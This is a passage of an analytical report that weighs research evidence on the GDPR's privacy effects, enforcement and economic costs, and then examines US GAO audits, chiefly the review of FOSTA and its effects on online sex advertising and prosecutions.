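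Because the websites are the same, the gap can't be due to Germans and Californians visiting different sites. But this is a snapshot with no measurements from before 2018, and websites may already have treated German visitors differently then. The EU's older ePrivacy Directive also requires consent for tracking cookies, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the GDPR. Yu and colleagues class enforcement in both Germany and Spain as high, so the gap might be smaller for a visitor in Bulgaria. However, 28% of the shared sites displayed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Some of these may have extended European practices to everyone, in which case the comparison understates the influence of EU law.

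The main count also covers only visitors who ignore the cookie banner. European visitors should be best protected in this case, because EU rules require websites to wait for consent. On a sample of 36 sites visited from Germany, ignoring the banner led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections than interacting with it. If the same ratio held for all the shared sites, a German visitor who clicked through the banners would encounter about eight trackers per site, not far below the average outside the EU.

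A legal requirement to obtain consent doesn't guarantee low tracking. South Korea also requires consent, yet 76% of its popular local websites connected to at least one tracker without the visitor clicking anything. In Germany, 45% of popular local sites connected to a tracker. Only 1.8% of the Korean sites displayed a banner, and Yu and colleagues suggest that many Korean sites are not complying.

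### Whether people can refuse

If protection depends on the cookie banner, people need to be able to refuse as easily as they accept. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used two web archives to reconstruct old banners on 11,364 websites in 30 European countries, at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 websites where the researchers detected a banner throughout the period, the number with both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%).

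A tenfold rise is probably too large to be a measurement error, but the levels are rough estimates. In a manual check of 500 websites, the researchers' method captured 53.2% of the banners that a person could find. The tool they used catches only about two-thirds of banners that lack a reject option. The archives also recorded the websites from the United States, where some sites don't show the banner that Europeans see. Among banners from known suppliers, the share the method missed grew from 41% in 2018 to 50% in 2024. This would distort the trend if the missed banners differed from the others, although Dimova and colleagues found them spread across many suppliers.

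Taken at face value, the figures mean that more than two-thirds of these websites still offered no way to refuse six years after the law began to apply. Miller and colleagues also cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which some websites kept tracking people who had refused. The websites' operators may do this deliberately to protect their income, or they may not know which trackers are still active.

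### What changed for consumers

Some people did use the right to refuse. Aridor, Che and Salz estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers a company could observe across travel websites by 12.5%. The remaining consumers were worth more to advertisers on average. They should also be easier to predict, because the data no longer includes the short histories of people who delete their cookies. The company's predictions did not become significantly worse despite the loss of data. The law therefore helped those who refused, but it may have left those who consented slightly more exposed.

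A fair choice can also lead more people to consent. In the telecoms experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, a consent request that met GDPR standards raised the share of customers who agreed, according to Miller and colleagues. People may be more willing to share data with a phone company they already deal with than with dozens of advertising firms they have never heard of. If the GDPR's purpose is to give people control, the additional consent is as much a success as the opt-outs, though it would look like a failure if privacy were measured by counting trackers.

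Surveys can measure whether people feel in control of their data, but the answers are hard to interpret. People may feel in control after clicking "reject" even if the website ignores the click, or feel less in control than before because banners have revealed tracking that used to be invisible. Li and colleagues classify studies of perception separately from studies of effects, and consider survey evidence too partial to show how the law works in practice. They note that even the European Commission's first review cited a survey of public awareness to support its claim of success. Awareness is a weaker measure than perceived control, since people can know that a law exists without benefiting from it.

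Evidence on willingness to pay has a similar weakness. Miller says that 99% of users are unwilling to pay for privacy when a website offers a choice between paying and being tracked, and that most people click "accept all". The summary gives no data to support the 99% figure. Even if it is right, people may refuse because they can read the news elsewhere, don't trust the promise of privacy, or think the law already entitles them to it. If a website has no reject button, clicking "accept all" reveals little about users' preferences.

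### One law, many regulators

The GDPR's other aim is to let personal data move freely, and lawmakers pursued it by replacing different national laws with one set of rules. The rules are now much more uniform on paper. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to Peukert and colleagues. The same maximum now applies everywhere.

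National authorities still enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case, but the other authorities concerned keep considerable power over the outcome. A staff shortage at any of them can slow the case. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central data protection board, cited by Johnson and colleagues, 21 of 30 authorities said they did not have enough people, money or technical resources.

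The authorities also disagree about what the law requires. Some insist that cookie banners show the accept and reject buttons on the same screen, while Italy's authority has discouraged giving the two buttons equal prominence. Dimova and colleagues collected figures for 23 countries that show how much practice differs. Some of these figures appear below.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidance on banners |
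|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | none recorded | 2020 |
| Austria | 44.4% | 19 | none recorded | 2023 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
| Belgium | 31.0% | 34 | €0.6 million | 2023 |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | €0.04 million | none recorded |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |

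Some of these percentages rest on few websites. Denmark's, for example, represents 40 sites out of 66.

Countries were probably more alike in 2018, but only because hardly any website offered a reject option. The gap opened as some countries improved faster than others, so it does not show that the GDPR made countries less alike in any way that matters. Cookie banners are also an awkward test of the GDPR's uniformity. The duty to ask before placing cookies comes from the ePrivacy Directive, which each country writes into its own law, while the GDPR defines what counts as valid consent.

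Some of the differences between countries are older than the GDPR. In a 2008 survey of 4,835 organisations that handle personal data, which Johnson and colleagues used to measure strictness, the regulators in Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest and those in Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. In 2024, the share of banners with a reject option was below average in Bulgaria (14%) and Greece (21%), but also in Sweden (27%), so a strict reputation did not guarantee compliance. None of these figures shows whether data moves more freely between EU countries, which would take evidence on what firms do across borders.

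### How much enforcement explains

Dimova and colleagues found that countries with more cookie cases tended to have more banners with a reject option. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reject options were more strongly correlated with having published guidance, at 0.62. Vincent Toubiana, a co-author, works at CNIL, the French authority, whose influence is part of what the study assesses.

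These correlations do not show that regulators caused the improvement. They come from 23 countries and do not adjust for income, public attitudes to privacy or anything else that might make firms comply. Most of the countries without guidance are in central and eastern Europe, so the comparison is partly between regions. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance and still did slightly better than France. The researchers suggest that Slovak websites may have responded to regulators elsewhere. This is plausible and, if true, makes the number of cases in a country a poor measure of the pressure on its websites.

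The timing of changes in France is more informative. At the turn of 2022, CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies hard to refuse. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French websites were compliant by March 2022 and that a further 22% became compliant by September. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published recommendations in 2020, or when its grace period for following them ended in March 2021. Fines therefore seem to have mattered more than guidance in France, although guidance had the stronger correlation across countries. Reject buttons also spread elsewhere in 2022, so some of the French increase might have happened without the fines.

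The privacy campaign group noyb filed complaints in May 2021 about 500 websites that used cookie banners from the supplier OneTrust, after contacting the owners. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. The complaints probably caused much of this change, because they targeted particular websites and the response came quickly. Measuring how much would require comparing these sites with similar ones that received no complaint.

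The banner suppliers seem to have done little. Dimova and colleagues found similar improvements on websites with a supplier's banner and on websites that built their own, and no supplier ever had a reject option on all its customers' banners. They conclude that website owners made most of the changes. Three suppliers held 62% of the market in 2024, so regulators might reach more websites by acting against those suppliers than by pursuing owners one at a time.

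Other claims about enforcement have less evidence behind them. Miller says that trackers declined after a €50 million fine against Google in 2019 and later rebounded, but gives no figures. In the underlying study, Miller and colleagues report that trackers in both groups rose from December 2018 onwards, so any decline was probably small or brief. Yu and colleagues report that by March 2026 EU authorities had issued 833 fines for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, worth about €3 billion in total. This shows that authorities are now active, but not whether the fines changed other companies' behaviour.

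A stronger test is possible because national authorities acted at different times. The Netherlands published guidance on cookie banners in 2019, Italy in 2021 and Austria in 2023. Researchers could use these dates the way Romanosky and colleagues used the staggered start of breach-notification laws. Spillovers would again be a problem, since Google responded to the French fine by changing its banner across the EU.

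## What the GDPR cost firms and markets

Economists have studied the GDPR's costs far more than its benefits, because firms leave records of the data they store, the money they raise and the products they launch. Johnson concluded in 2023 that most, but not all, of this research had found harm to firms. How much harm researchers found depends heavily on what they measured and what they assumed would have happened without the law.

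### Less data in the cloud

The broadest evidence comes from cloud computing, where firms rent storage and processing power over the internet. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) used the records of one of the largest cloud providers. Johnson identifies the provider as Microsoft, where one of the co-authors works.

The study compared firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, about 16,000 in each group. Excluding firms active in both regions made the comparison cleaner but removed most multinationals. The study matched firms by industry and earlier cloud use, and the two groups had followed similar trends before May 2018. European firms' storage fell relative to American firms' by 12.9% in the GDPR's first year and 25.7% in the second. Their computing fell by 7.8% and then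 15.4%.

These percentages are slightly too high because they are differences in logarithms. A difference of −0.257 corresponds to a fall of 22.7%, and −0.154 to a fall of 14.3%. The falls are also relative to American firms, so European firms may not have deleted any data. For example, if American firms' storage had grown from 100 terabytes to 150, European firms' storage would still have grown from 100 to about 116.

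A firm that moved its files to a rival provider or its own servers would also appear to have cut back. But Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used only this provider, and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. Firms that ran no web services in the cloud also cut back, so cookie banners can't be the whole explanation.

The GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, so a fall in storage is partly what lawmakers wanted. The law worked as intended if a shop stopped keeping ten years of customers' addresses, but it did harm if a manufacturer gave up records that helped it predict faults. The cloud records show how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what was in them. Computing fell too, and a firm that deleted only idle files would have had no reason to compute less, so firms would probably have used some of the missing data. But profiling customers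 also uses computing, so the drop doesn't show that the public lost anything.

### From stored data to production costs

To turn these changes into a cost, Demirer and colleagues modelled how firms combine data and computing. In their model, a firm that minimises its costs chooses the two in this ratio:

data / computing = k × (price of computing / price of data)^σ

Here k reflects how the firm works, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily it replaces one input with the other. They estimated that σ ranged from 0.32 for manufacturing to 0.44 for software, which means firms find it hard to replace data with computing. They then estimated how much the cost of data must have risen to explain the change in each firm's ratio, after allowing for changes in cloud prices. With σ at 0.4, for example, a 22.4% rise in the cost of data would lower the ratio by about 8%.

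One study estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of storing data by 22.4% on average. An earlier version of the study estimated 20%, which is why other writers describe the GDPR as a 20% tax on data storage. The effect on a firm's total costs is much smaller, because firms spend more on computing than on storage, and far more on staff and equipment than on either.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
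|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Across the industries they studied, this comes to €18.1 billion a year. Larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data.

Manufacturers have the lowest cost increase in the table even though they cut storage the most. The model calculates the cost from the ratio between storage and computing, which changed little because manufacturers also cut computing heavily. This is a weakness, because the GDPR regulates the processing of data as well as its storage. If it made both more expensive by the same percentage, the ratio would stay the same and the model would show no cost increase.

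The €18.1 billion also covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. It leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and any loss from products that firms never developed. Survey estimates of compliance costs cited in the paper range widely, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, partly because the surveys covered different kinds of firms.

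### Fewer venture deals

Investors' decisions are one way to look for lost innovation. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared funding deals for young technology companies in the EU with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR began to apply, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. The larger fall among data-reliant companies supports the case that the GDPR was responsible, since a general European slowdown would have been less likely to hit them harder.

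The researchers found a similar fall when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, excluding the United States. The double counting of money that moved from Europe to America is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

A later study by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, suggests that American investors were responsible for much of the decline. It extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated deals by the home of the lead investor. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. The 12.98% fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant, so there may have been no fall. But the probability that American and European investors would fund a deal together rose by about 37%, mainly because more Americans joined deals that Europeans led. Jia and colleagues suggest that distant investors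 find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with the GDPR, and so prefer to rely on a local partner.

Fewer deals do not necessarily mean a loss of useful innovation. Some start-ups that went unfunded might have become valuable companies, while others might have depended on collecting data without permission, which the GDPR was meant to discourage. Neither study could show which kind lost more funding.

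### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's cost comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law began to apply. The paper estimates that the drop in new apps would, in the long run, reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by 32%.

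Janßen and colleagues had no usable comparison group. They compared apps from EU developers with apps from six other places, including India, Japan and Israel. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of the EU apps disappeared, against 37.7% to 50% of the others. They take this as evidence that the law affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if something other than the GDPR had caused the exits.

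Google's own conduct is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in the number of apps on its store. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) accepts that the fall was sharp, but argues that the study by Janßen and colleagues probably overestimated how much of it was due to the GDPR. It criticizes the study for lacking a control condition and for omitting Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps, which Google stepped up at about the same time. Apple's store serves many of the same European users but had no comparable drop. The Irish Times also pointed to a blog post in which Google reported rejecting 55% more new apps and removing 66% more malicious ones in 2018. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies, but concluded that the changes they knew of came too early or too late to explain the exits.

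Some of their evidence does point to the GDPR. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. However, a clean-up by Google could also have removed a larger share of intrusive apps. More directly, one in seven of the 650 German developers the researchers surveyed said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The GDPR therefore probably caused some of the million exits, but the survey can't show how many.

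The fall in new apps mattered more to consumers than the exits did. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, and the 32% loss of consumer surplus comes from apps that developers never launched. Google's clean-up can't fully explain the fall in new apps, because their number also roughly halved in Apple's store. But the decline began in both stores before May 2018. The researchers think developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing app market could have produced the same pattern.

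The 32% estimate also assumes that the GDPR eliminated apps at random, regardless of how successful they would have been. In the data, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, while the number of all new apps fell by 47.2%, so weak apps were more likely to be missing than strong ones. Since the estimate also attributes the whole fall in new apps to the GDPR, the true loss was probably smaller.

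### Lost visits and unrecorded visits

Schmitt, Miller and Skiera (2021), in *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior*, tracked traffic to 6,286 websites from ten months before the GDPR to 18 months after it. A later version, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024), covers 6,387 sites and estimates that weekly visits fell by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. The smallest sites and sites that people visit for pleasure lost the most traffic, while nearly a quarter of all sites had significant gains.

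Other researchers disagree about the size of the fall. Johnson cites one study that found a 15% reduction in 2019 and another, by Lefrere and colleagues, that found traffic to European sites was fairly stable.

Part of the disagreement may come from unrecorded visits. The 2021 study used estimates from SimilarWeb, which draws partly on analytics data that websites share. That data omits visitors who refuse analytics, and Johnson notes that it is unclear how SimilarWeb adjusts for them.

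The same fall in recorded visits after the GDPR could mean that fewer people came to a site or that fewer agreed to be recorded. Suppose a shop's analytics software recorded 1,000 visitors a week before the GDPR and 880 afterwards (invented figures). If 1,000 people still come and 120 of them refuse to be recorded, the shop has as many customers as before, and those 120 have the privacy they asked for. If only 880 people come, because the shop can no longer target its advertising well, and the software records all of them, the shop has lost business and nobody has gained any privacy.

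Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried to separate the two using Adobe's analytics data from 1,084 online firms. As noted earlier, this study found that recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by about 12%. In an earlier version, they attributed at least 0.8 percentage points of the fall to people who opted out of data collection. Johnson reports that at least about 0.5 points were a real loss caused by weaker marketing. The remaining points, more than ten of the 12, could be a gain in privacy, a loss of business or both.

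The same doubt applies to the 10.02% fall in visits. The fall grew as enforcement increased, which could mean that the GDPR drove more people away or that more websites began to respect refusals of consent.

### Concentration among technology vendors

Before the GDPR applied, some economists warned that privacy law would favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and software over more customers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, and separately Peukert and colleagues, tested this for the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising and analytics. Both groups found that the vendor market became more concentrated just after the GDPR began to apply.

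The likely reason is that websites that dropped vendors tended to keep the large ones. If a site uses both a market leader and a small rival for the same job, dropping the small one is an easy way to reduce legal risk. Johnson and co-authors found no evidence that visitors caused the shift by refusing small vendors more often, since websites rarely showed their vendor lists prominently.

Websites' use of vendors later recovered, as the section on privacy described, so the initial shift may not have lasted. But Johnson reports that vendor use fell and concentration rose again around two later events, an industry update to consent tools in late 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in April 2021. This makes it more likely that pressure to comply was the cause, because a coincidence would have had to happen three times. The concentration figures don't show whether websites then paid higher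 prices or received worse service.

### Studies that found little or no harm

Company accounts suggest a smaller cost than the app or venture studies do. According to CNIL, Frey and Presidente (2024) found that the profits of EU technology firms fell by 2.1% but their sales did not, which looks like the result of compliance costs rather than lost customers. They also found higher pay for compliance staff and more patents on GDPR-related technology. An earlier study by Koski and Valmari, which Johnson reviews, covered nearly 267,000 European and American firms up to 2018. It found no significant change in profit margins overall but a 1.9% reduction in data-intensive sectors.

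Findings from company accounts differ. Chen and colleagues studied almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries and found that both profits and sales fell more in industries that sell more to the EU. Accounts also exclude companies that never started, so a modest fall in profits could coincide with a serious loss of new firms.

Publishers also seemed likely to suffer, because many depend on targeted advertising. Lefrere and colleagues found that European news and media sites kept producing as much new content as before, with no fall relative to American sites. A separate study of one large publisher found only a modest drop in advertising revenue, which the researchers attributed to most visitors giving consent. These results may partly reflect weak compliance, since many publishers were using as many trackers as before within months, so strict enforcement might cost them more.

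Studies disagree about how the GDPR affected innovation. CNIL reports that Frey, Presidente and Andres found no statistically significant effect on AI patents, and it reads the wider literature as showing a shift towards technologies that protect privacy. Chen and colleagues estimated a 30% rise in patents among IT service firms, but the estimate is very imprecise. In a 2018 survey of German firms, 35.0% said data protection law hampered their innovation and 4.7% said it helped. Blind and colleagues, the researchers behind the survey, also found that innovation became more incremental and less radical. Patent counts could miss this change because a minor improvement and a new kind of product can each produce one patent.

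The clearest potential benefit to firms is better security. CNIL cites two studies, by Buckley and colleagues and by Frailey, that found gains in cybersecurity, but says that few researchers have looked for such benefits. Koutroumpis and colleagues, whose study Johnson reviews, found that demand for cybersecurity workers rose by 52% in British sectors that received more attention from the privacy regulator. These workers are an expense for employers but may also protect customers, so the increase is ambiguous in the same way as the fall in storage. The study also found that 12% fewer firms entered these sectors and 13% more left.

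### Why there is no estimate of the total

A full account of the GDPR's effects would add up the gains and losses of everyone it affected, including people who never noticed it. Researchers have estimated some of the costs in money but have hardly begun to estimate the benefits.

Johnson cites a survey in which Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of the rights the GDPR gives them. The answer was €6.50 a month. Multiplied by about 450 million EU residents, that comes to roughly €35 billion a year, almost double the €18.1 billion production cost. This comparison doesn't show that the GDPR pays for itself, because students are not typical Europeans, people often name sums in surveys that they wouldn't actually pay, and the cost figure leaves out fixed costs and lost products.

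A British estimate, cited by CNIL, valued more control over personal data at £1.1 billion a year for UK consumers, or about £16 per person, compared with €78 in the Polish study. The two surveys asked about different things, and there is no agreement on what a person gains when a company knows less about them.

The effect on GDP is also hard to estimate. CNIL describes early estimates as exploratory and says later evidence has not confirmed them. To model the whole economy, researchers would need to trace how compliance costs changed prices and how workers and investment then moved between sectors, but they have not studied these steps.

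They also cannot measure the effect from national accounts. A cost of €18.1 billion is about a thousandth of EU output, and growth ordinarily varies by far more than that from year to year. GDP would also be a poor measure of this law's success, because it captures little of the value of free apps and none of the value of privacy.

### Two readings of the evidence

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, one critical assessment of the GDPR, draws on Johnson's review and points to harm to start-ups, innovation and competition. On this view, the GDPR did the most harm by preventing companies and products from appearing, a loss that compliance budgets don't include. Janßen and colleagues go further and argue that the GDPR substantially reduced innovation, whatever its benefits for privacy.

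CNIL, by contrast, argues that costs may have been smaller than industry sometimes claims, and that the research looks one-sided because so few people have measured the benefits. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Johnson, who reports many of the harms, also accepts that economists may have neglected what the law was meant to achieve.

The critics have good evidence that the GDPR imposed costs. These costs appear in cloud records, venture deals and company accounts, and they tend to fall more heavily on small firms. The critics have weaker evidence about how large the costs were, because the most alarming figure, the 32% loss in the app market, comes from a study without a comparison group. CNIL is also right that some benefits have not been measured, but those benefits could turn out to be small.

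Better records could settle some of this. Google knows which apps it removed and which ones developers withdrew, and those figures would show how much of the 2018 drop came from Google's removals. Websites' servers handle every visit, including those from people who refuse analytics, so anonymous server totals could separate lost visits from unrecorded ones. Payment companies could similarly check the figures for online sales.

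Lost innovation is harder to observe, but researchers could compare the success rates of start-ups funded before and after May 2018. If investors had mainly stopped funding weak companies, the later group should succeed more often. A similar success rate would suggest that good companies went unfunded too. The most useful addition to the cloud study would be a sample of firms willing to say what kinds of data they stopped keeping and how they had used it.

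Evidence on benefits would need to be just as concrete. Researchers could test whether firms that cut their stored data later exposed fewer people's records in breaches, provided they could count breaches that firms don't report. They could also offer people real money to give up particular GDPR rights, which would show the value of those rights better than asking students what they would pay.

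## What US government audits of technology laws found

Academics produced most of the evidence on the GDPR and chose their own questions. In the United States, Congress can ask GAO questions about a law, and what GAO finds depends heavily on what legislators thought to ask.

### How a GAO review works

GAO begins a review when members of Congress request one or a statute requires it. Two members of the House of Representatives, for example, requested its 2007 study of how agencies review their own rules. GAO turns the request into a few specific questions and decides what evidence would answer them. For a follow-up study in 2014, which took 11 months, GAO analysed the published review plans of 24 agencies, sent questionnaires to nine of them and brought their officials together for a discussion.

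GAO then sends a draft to the agencies concerned, which can dispute the findings or correct errors, and publishes the final version with any recommendations. It cannot change a law or make an agency follow its advice.

GAO tracks whether its recommendations are carried out, but one marked as implemented may not have been carried out in full. GAO's 2014 study made three recommendations, all to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' rules. GAO later marked all three "Closed – Implemented". One had called for better public reporting of agencies' reviews, including complete lists of finished reviews and links to the supporting analysis. In August 2017, GAO found the agencies' plans and progress updates on the archived website of the Obama administration, which had left office that January. It then closed the recommendation, reasoning that the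 lists and links had only been examples of what OMB could do.

Many GAO reviews of technology examine how well an agency manages something rather than what a law achieved. In *Cybersecurity* (September 2026), GAO called on the Department of Health and Human Services to strengthen its oversight of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and improve the service's security controls. Better controls could protect callers, but confirming this would require comparing security incidents before and after the change. In 2025, GAO also examined the sharing of cyber-threat information under a law due to expire that year.

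### What Congress asked about FOSTA

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects US websites from liability for what their users post. In 2018 Congress narrowed that protection with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed it for websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. US law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18.

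FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the platform contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences can sue for damages. In cases of reckless disregard, the court must also order the offender to pay restitution for victims' financial losses.

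The statute required GAO to report on the civil suits and restitution orders resulting from the aggravated offences. Congress did not ask whether fewer people were being trafficked, although the law's purpose was to reduce trafficking.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), published just over three years after FOSTA became law, found that courts had awarded no restitution or damages under it. Prosecutors had brought one case for an aggravated violation, in June 2020, against the owner of the advertising site CityXGuide. That case was still in progress in March 2021, when GAO last updated its figures, so no court could yet have ordered restitution.

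One person had sued for damages under FOSTA, seeking $26 million, and the court dismissed the case. Filter, an online magazine, reported that the plaintiff had sued a family, their lawyer and court officials rather than a website operator, and had cited 29 other federal statutes. The dismissal is therefore almost no evidence of whether trafficking victims can use FOSTA against a platform.

GAO's online summary states that prosecutors had used the law only once, and news coverage repeated this. The full report mentions an earlier case, from June 2019, which brings the total to two in three years, still very few. In that case, prosecutors charged the ordinary offence and the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. GAO left it out because Congress had asked only about aggravated offences.

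Justice Department officials told GAO that the number was low because the law was new, applying only to conduct from 11 April 2018 onwards, and because prosecutors were already succeeding with older laws against racketeering and money laundering. From 2014 to 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled commercial sex platforms, most of them under those older laws. The officials still saw some use for FOSTA, because it carries a higher maximum sentence than the older offences and gives prosecutors another charge to rely on if one fails.

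Even the figure of 11 took some effort to establish, because the Justice Department's databases could not be searched for cases against platform operators. GAO combined a partial list from the department with searches of press releases and an email to all 94 US attorneys' offices, two of which replied with four more possible cases. If the department had marked such cases in its records from the start, anyone could have quickly compared prosecutions before and after FOSTA.

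### The five days between the seizure and the law

GAO also examined what had happened to the market for online sex advertising, where several things changed within three weeks:

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | The Senate passes FOSTA |
| 23 March | Craigslist closes its US personal ads |
| 6 April | Federal authorities seize Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads |
| 11 April | FOSTA becomes law |

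Many operators then moved their sites overseas, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers spread across many platforms, including "sugar dating" sites and sites where buyers review sex workers, and no single site replaced Backpage. GAO concluded that it could not trace these changes to either the seizure or the law, because the two came only five days apart.

Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote and two weeks before the seizure of Backpage, so the prospect of liability under FOSTA was probably the reason. The government did not need FOSTA to shut down Backpage, the largest site, because the prosecution used racketeering and money laundering charges that already existed.

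Investigations also became harder. The FBI stated in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers had fallen significantly after the Backpage seizure. Officials explained that Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas operators abroad may not, and a formal request through a foreign government can take months or years. Some of this harm would have occurred without FOSTA, since the seizure did not depend on it.

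### Whether trafficking fell

Academics have tried to answer the question Congress left out. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) used a version of difference-in-differences to study 153 US cities in 2017 and 2018. Both closures affected every city, so it compared cities by how many sex ads per resident Backpage and Craigslist had carried beforehand.

The researchers found no effect on sex trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, killings of women or reported rapes. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, gives the estimates as a 2.5% fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7% rise in prostitution arrests, neither statistically significant. The researchers think the closures achieved little because the market moved so easily. Within six months, ads and visits on the remaining sites had grown by nearly as much as the two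 closed sites had lost, and about 75% of that growth was on offshore sites.

The blog's title goes further than the study, which measured the effects of the closures, not of the law. If the threat of prosecution under FOSTA had reduced trafficking equally in every city, a comparison between cities would not have detected it. Recorded trafficking cases are also a weak measure because they are rare, averaging about one per million residents a month, and depend on police activity as well as on crime. The researchers dropped October 2017 from their data because a national FBI operation had pushed that month's cases far above normal.

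A draft by an overlapping team suggests the opposite. In *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that prices on an escort review site rose by 7% to 17% for the youngest age group relative to older groups. They infer that fewer minors were for sale, since scarcity raises prices. This inference is indirect, because the site does not list anyone as under 18 and the ages were reviewers' guesses. The researchers had to assume that some of the youngest-looking people listed as adults were minors. Higher demand for young adults would also have raised these prices. The draft is interesting mainly because it looks for an effect that police records could miss, but its evidence is not strong enough to show that FOSTA worked.

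### Critics of FOSTA and what happened next

Opponents of FOSTA saw GAO's findings as confirming their warnings. In Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate*, Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was challenging the law in court, argued that it was unnecessary because prosecutors could already use other laws. Kate D'Adamo, an advocate for sex workers, told Filter that there had been "no benefit". Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the review, agreed that FOSTA had not led to many federal prosecutions, but warned that three years might be too soon to conclude that the law was of little use to law enforcement.

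The critics were right that prosecutors had hardly needed the new offence. Successful deterrence is a less convincing explanation for the small number of prosecutions, because advertising recovered rapidly on other sites.

GAO did not study sex workers' safety, so its review offers much less support for the critics' other main claim, that FOSTA endangered sex workers. Advocates argue that the closures took away tools for screening clients. Filter cites a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' collective, in which 33.8% of online sex workers reported more violence from clients and 72.45% reported greater economic instability. The survey suggests harm but had no comparison group. The study of 153 cities found no increase in rapes or killings of women, but it counted crimes against everyone, so it could have missed a rise in crimes against sex workers.

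The first conviction came in August 2021, two months after GAO published its report. CityXGuide's owner pleaded guilty to one FOSTA offence and one conspiracy offence under an older law, according to the Justice Department's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)* (2021). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (2022) reports a sentence of 97 months and the forfeiture of more than $15 million. Some of the older laws allow sentences of up to 20 years, so prosecutors might have obtained a similar sentence without FOSTA, but the extra charge may have helped them secure the plea.

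After the plea, the Justice Department asked victims to come forward so that prosecutors could request compensation for them. The sentencing announcement does not mention restitution. Forfeited money goes first to the government, so the $15 million does not show that victims received anything.

The D.C. Circuit has also narrowed FOSTA's legal meaning. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023), it rejected the challenge to the law but read it restrictively to avoid "grave constitutional concerns" (Konnath, 2023, *DC Circ. Upholds, Narrows Controversial Sex Trafficking Law*). As EFF explains the ruling, a platform loses its immunity only if it knowingly takes part in a trafficking venture, not if it merely should have known. Websites that closed services in 2018 were reacting to a law that looked broader, so data from before the ruling may be a poor guide to FOSTA's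 current effects.

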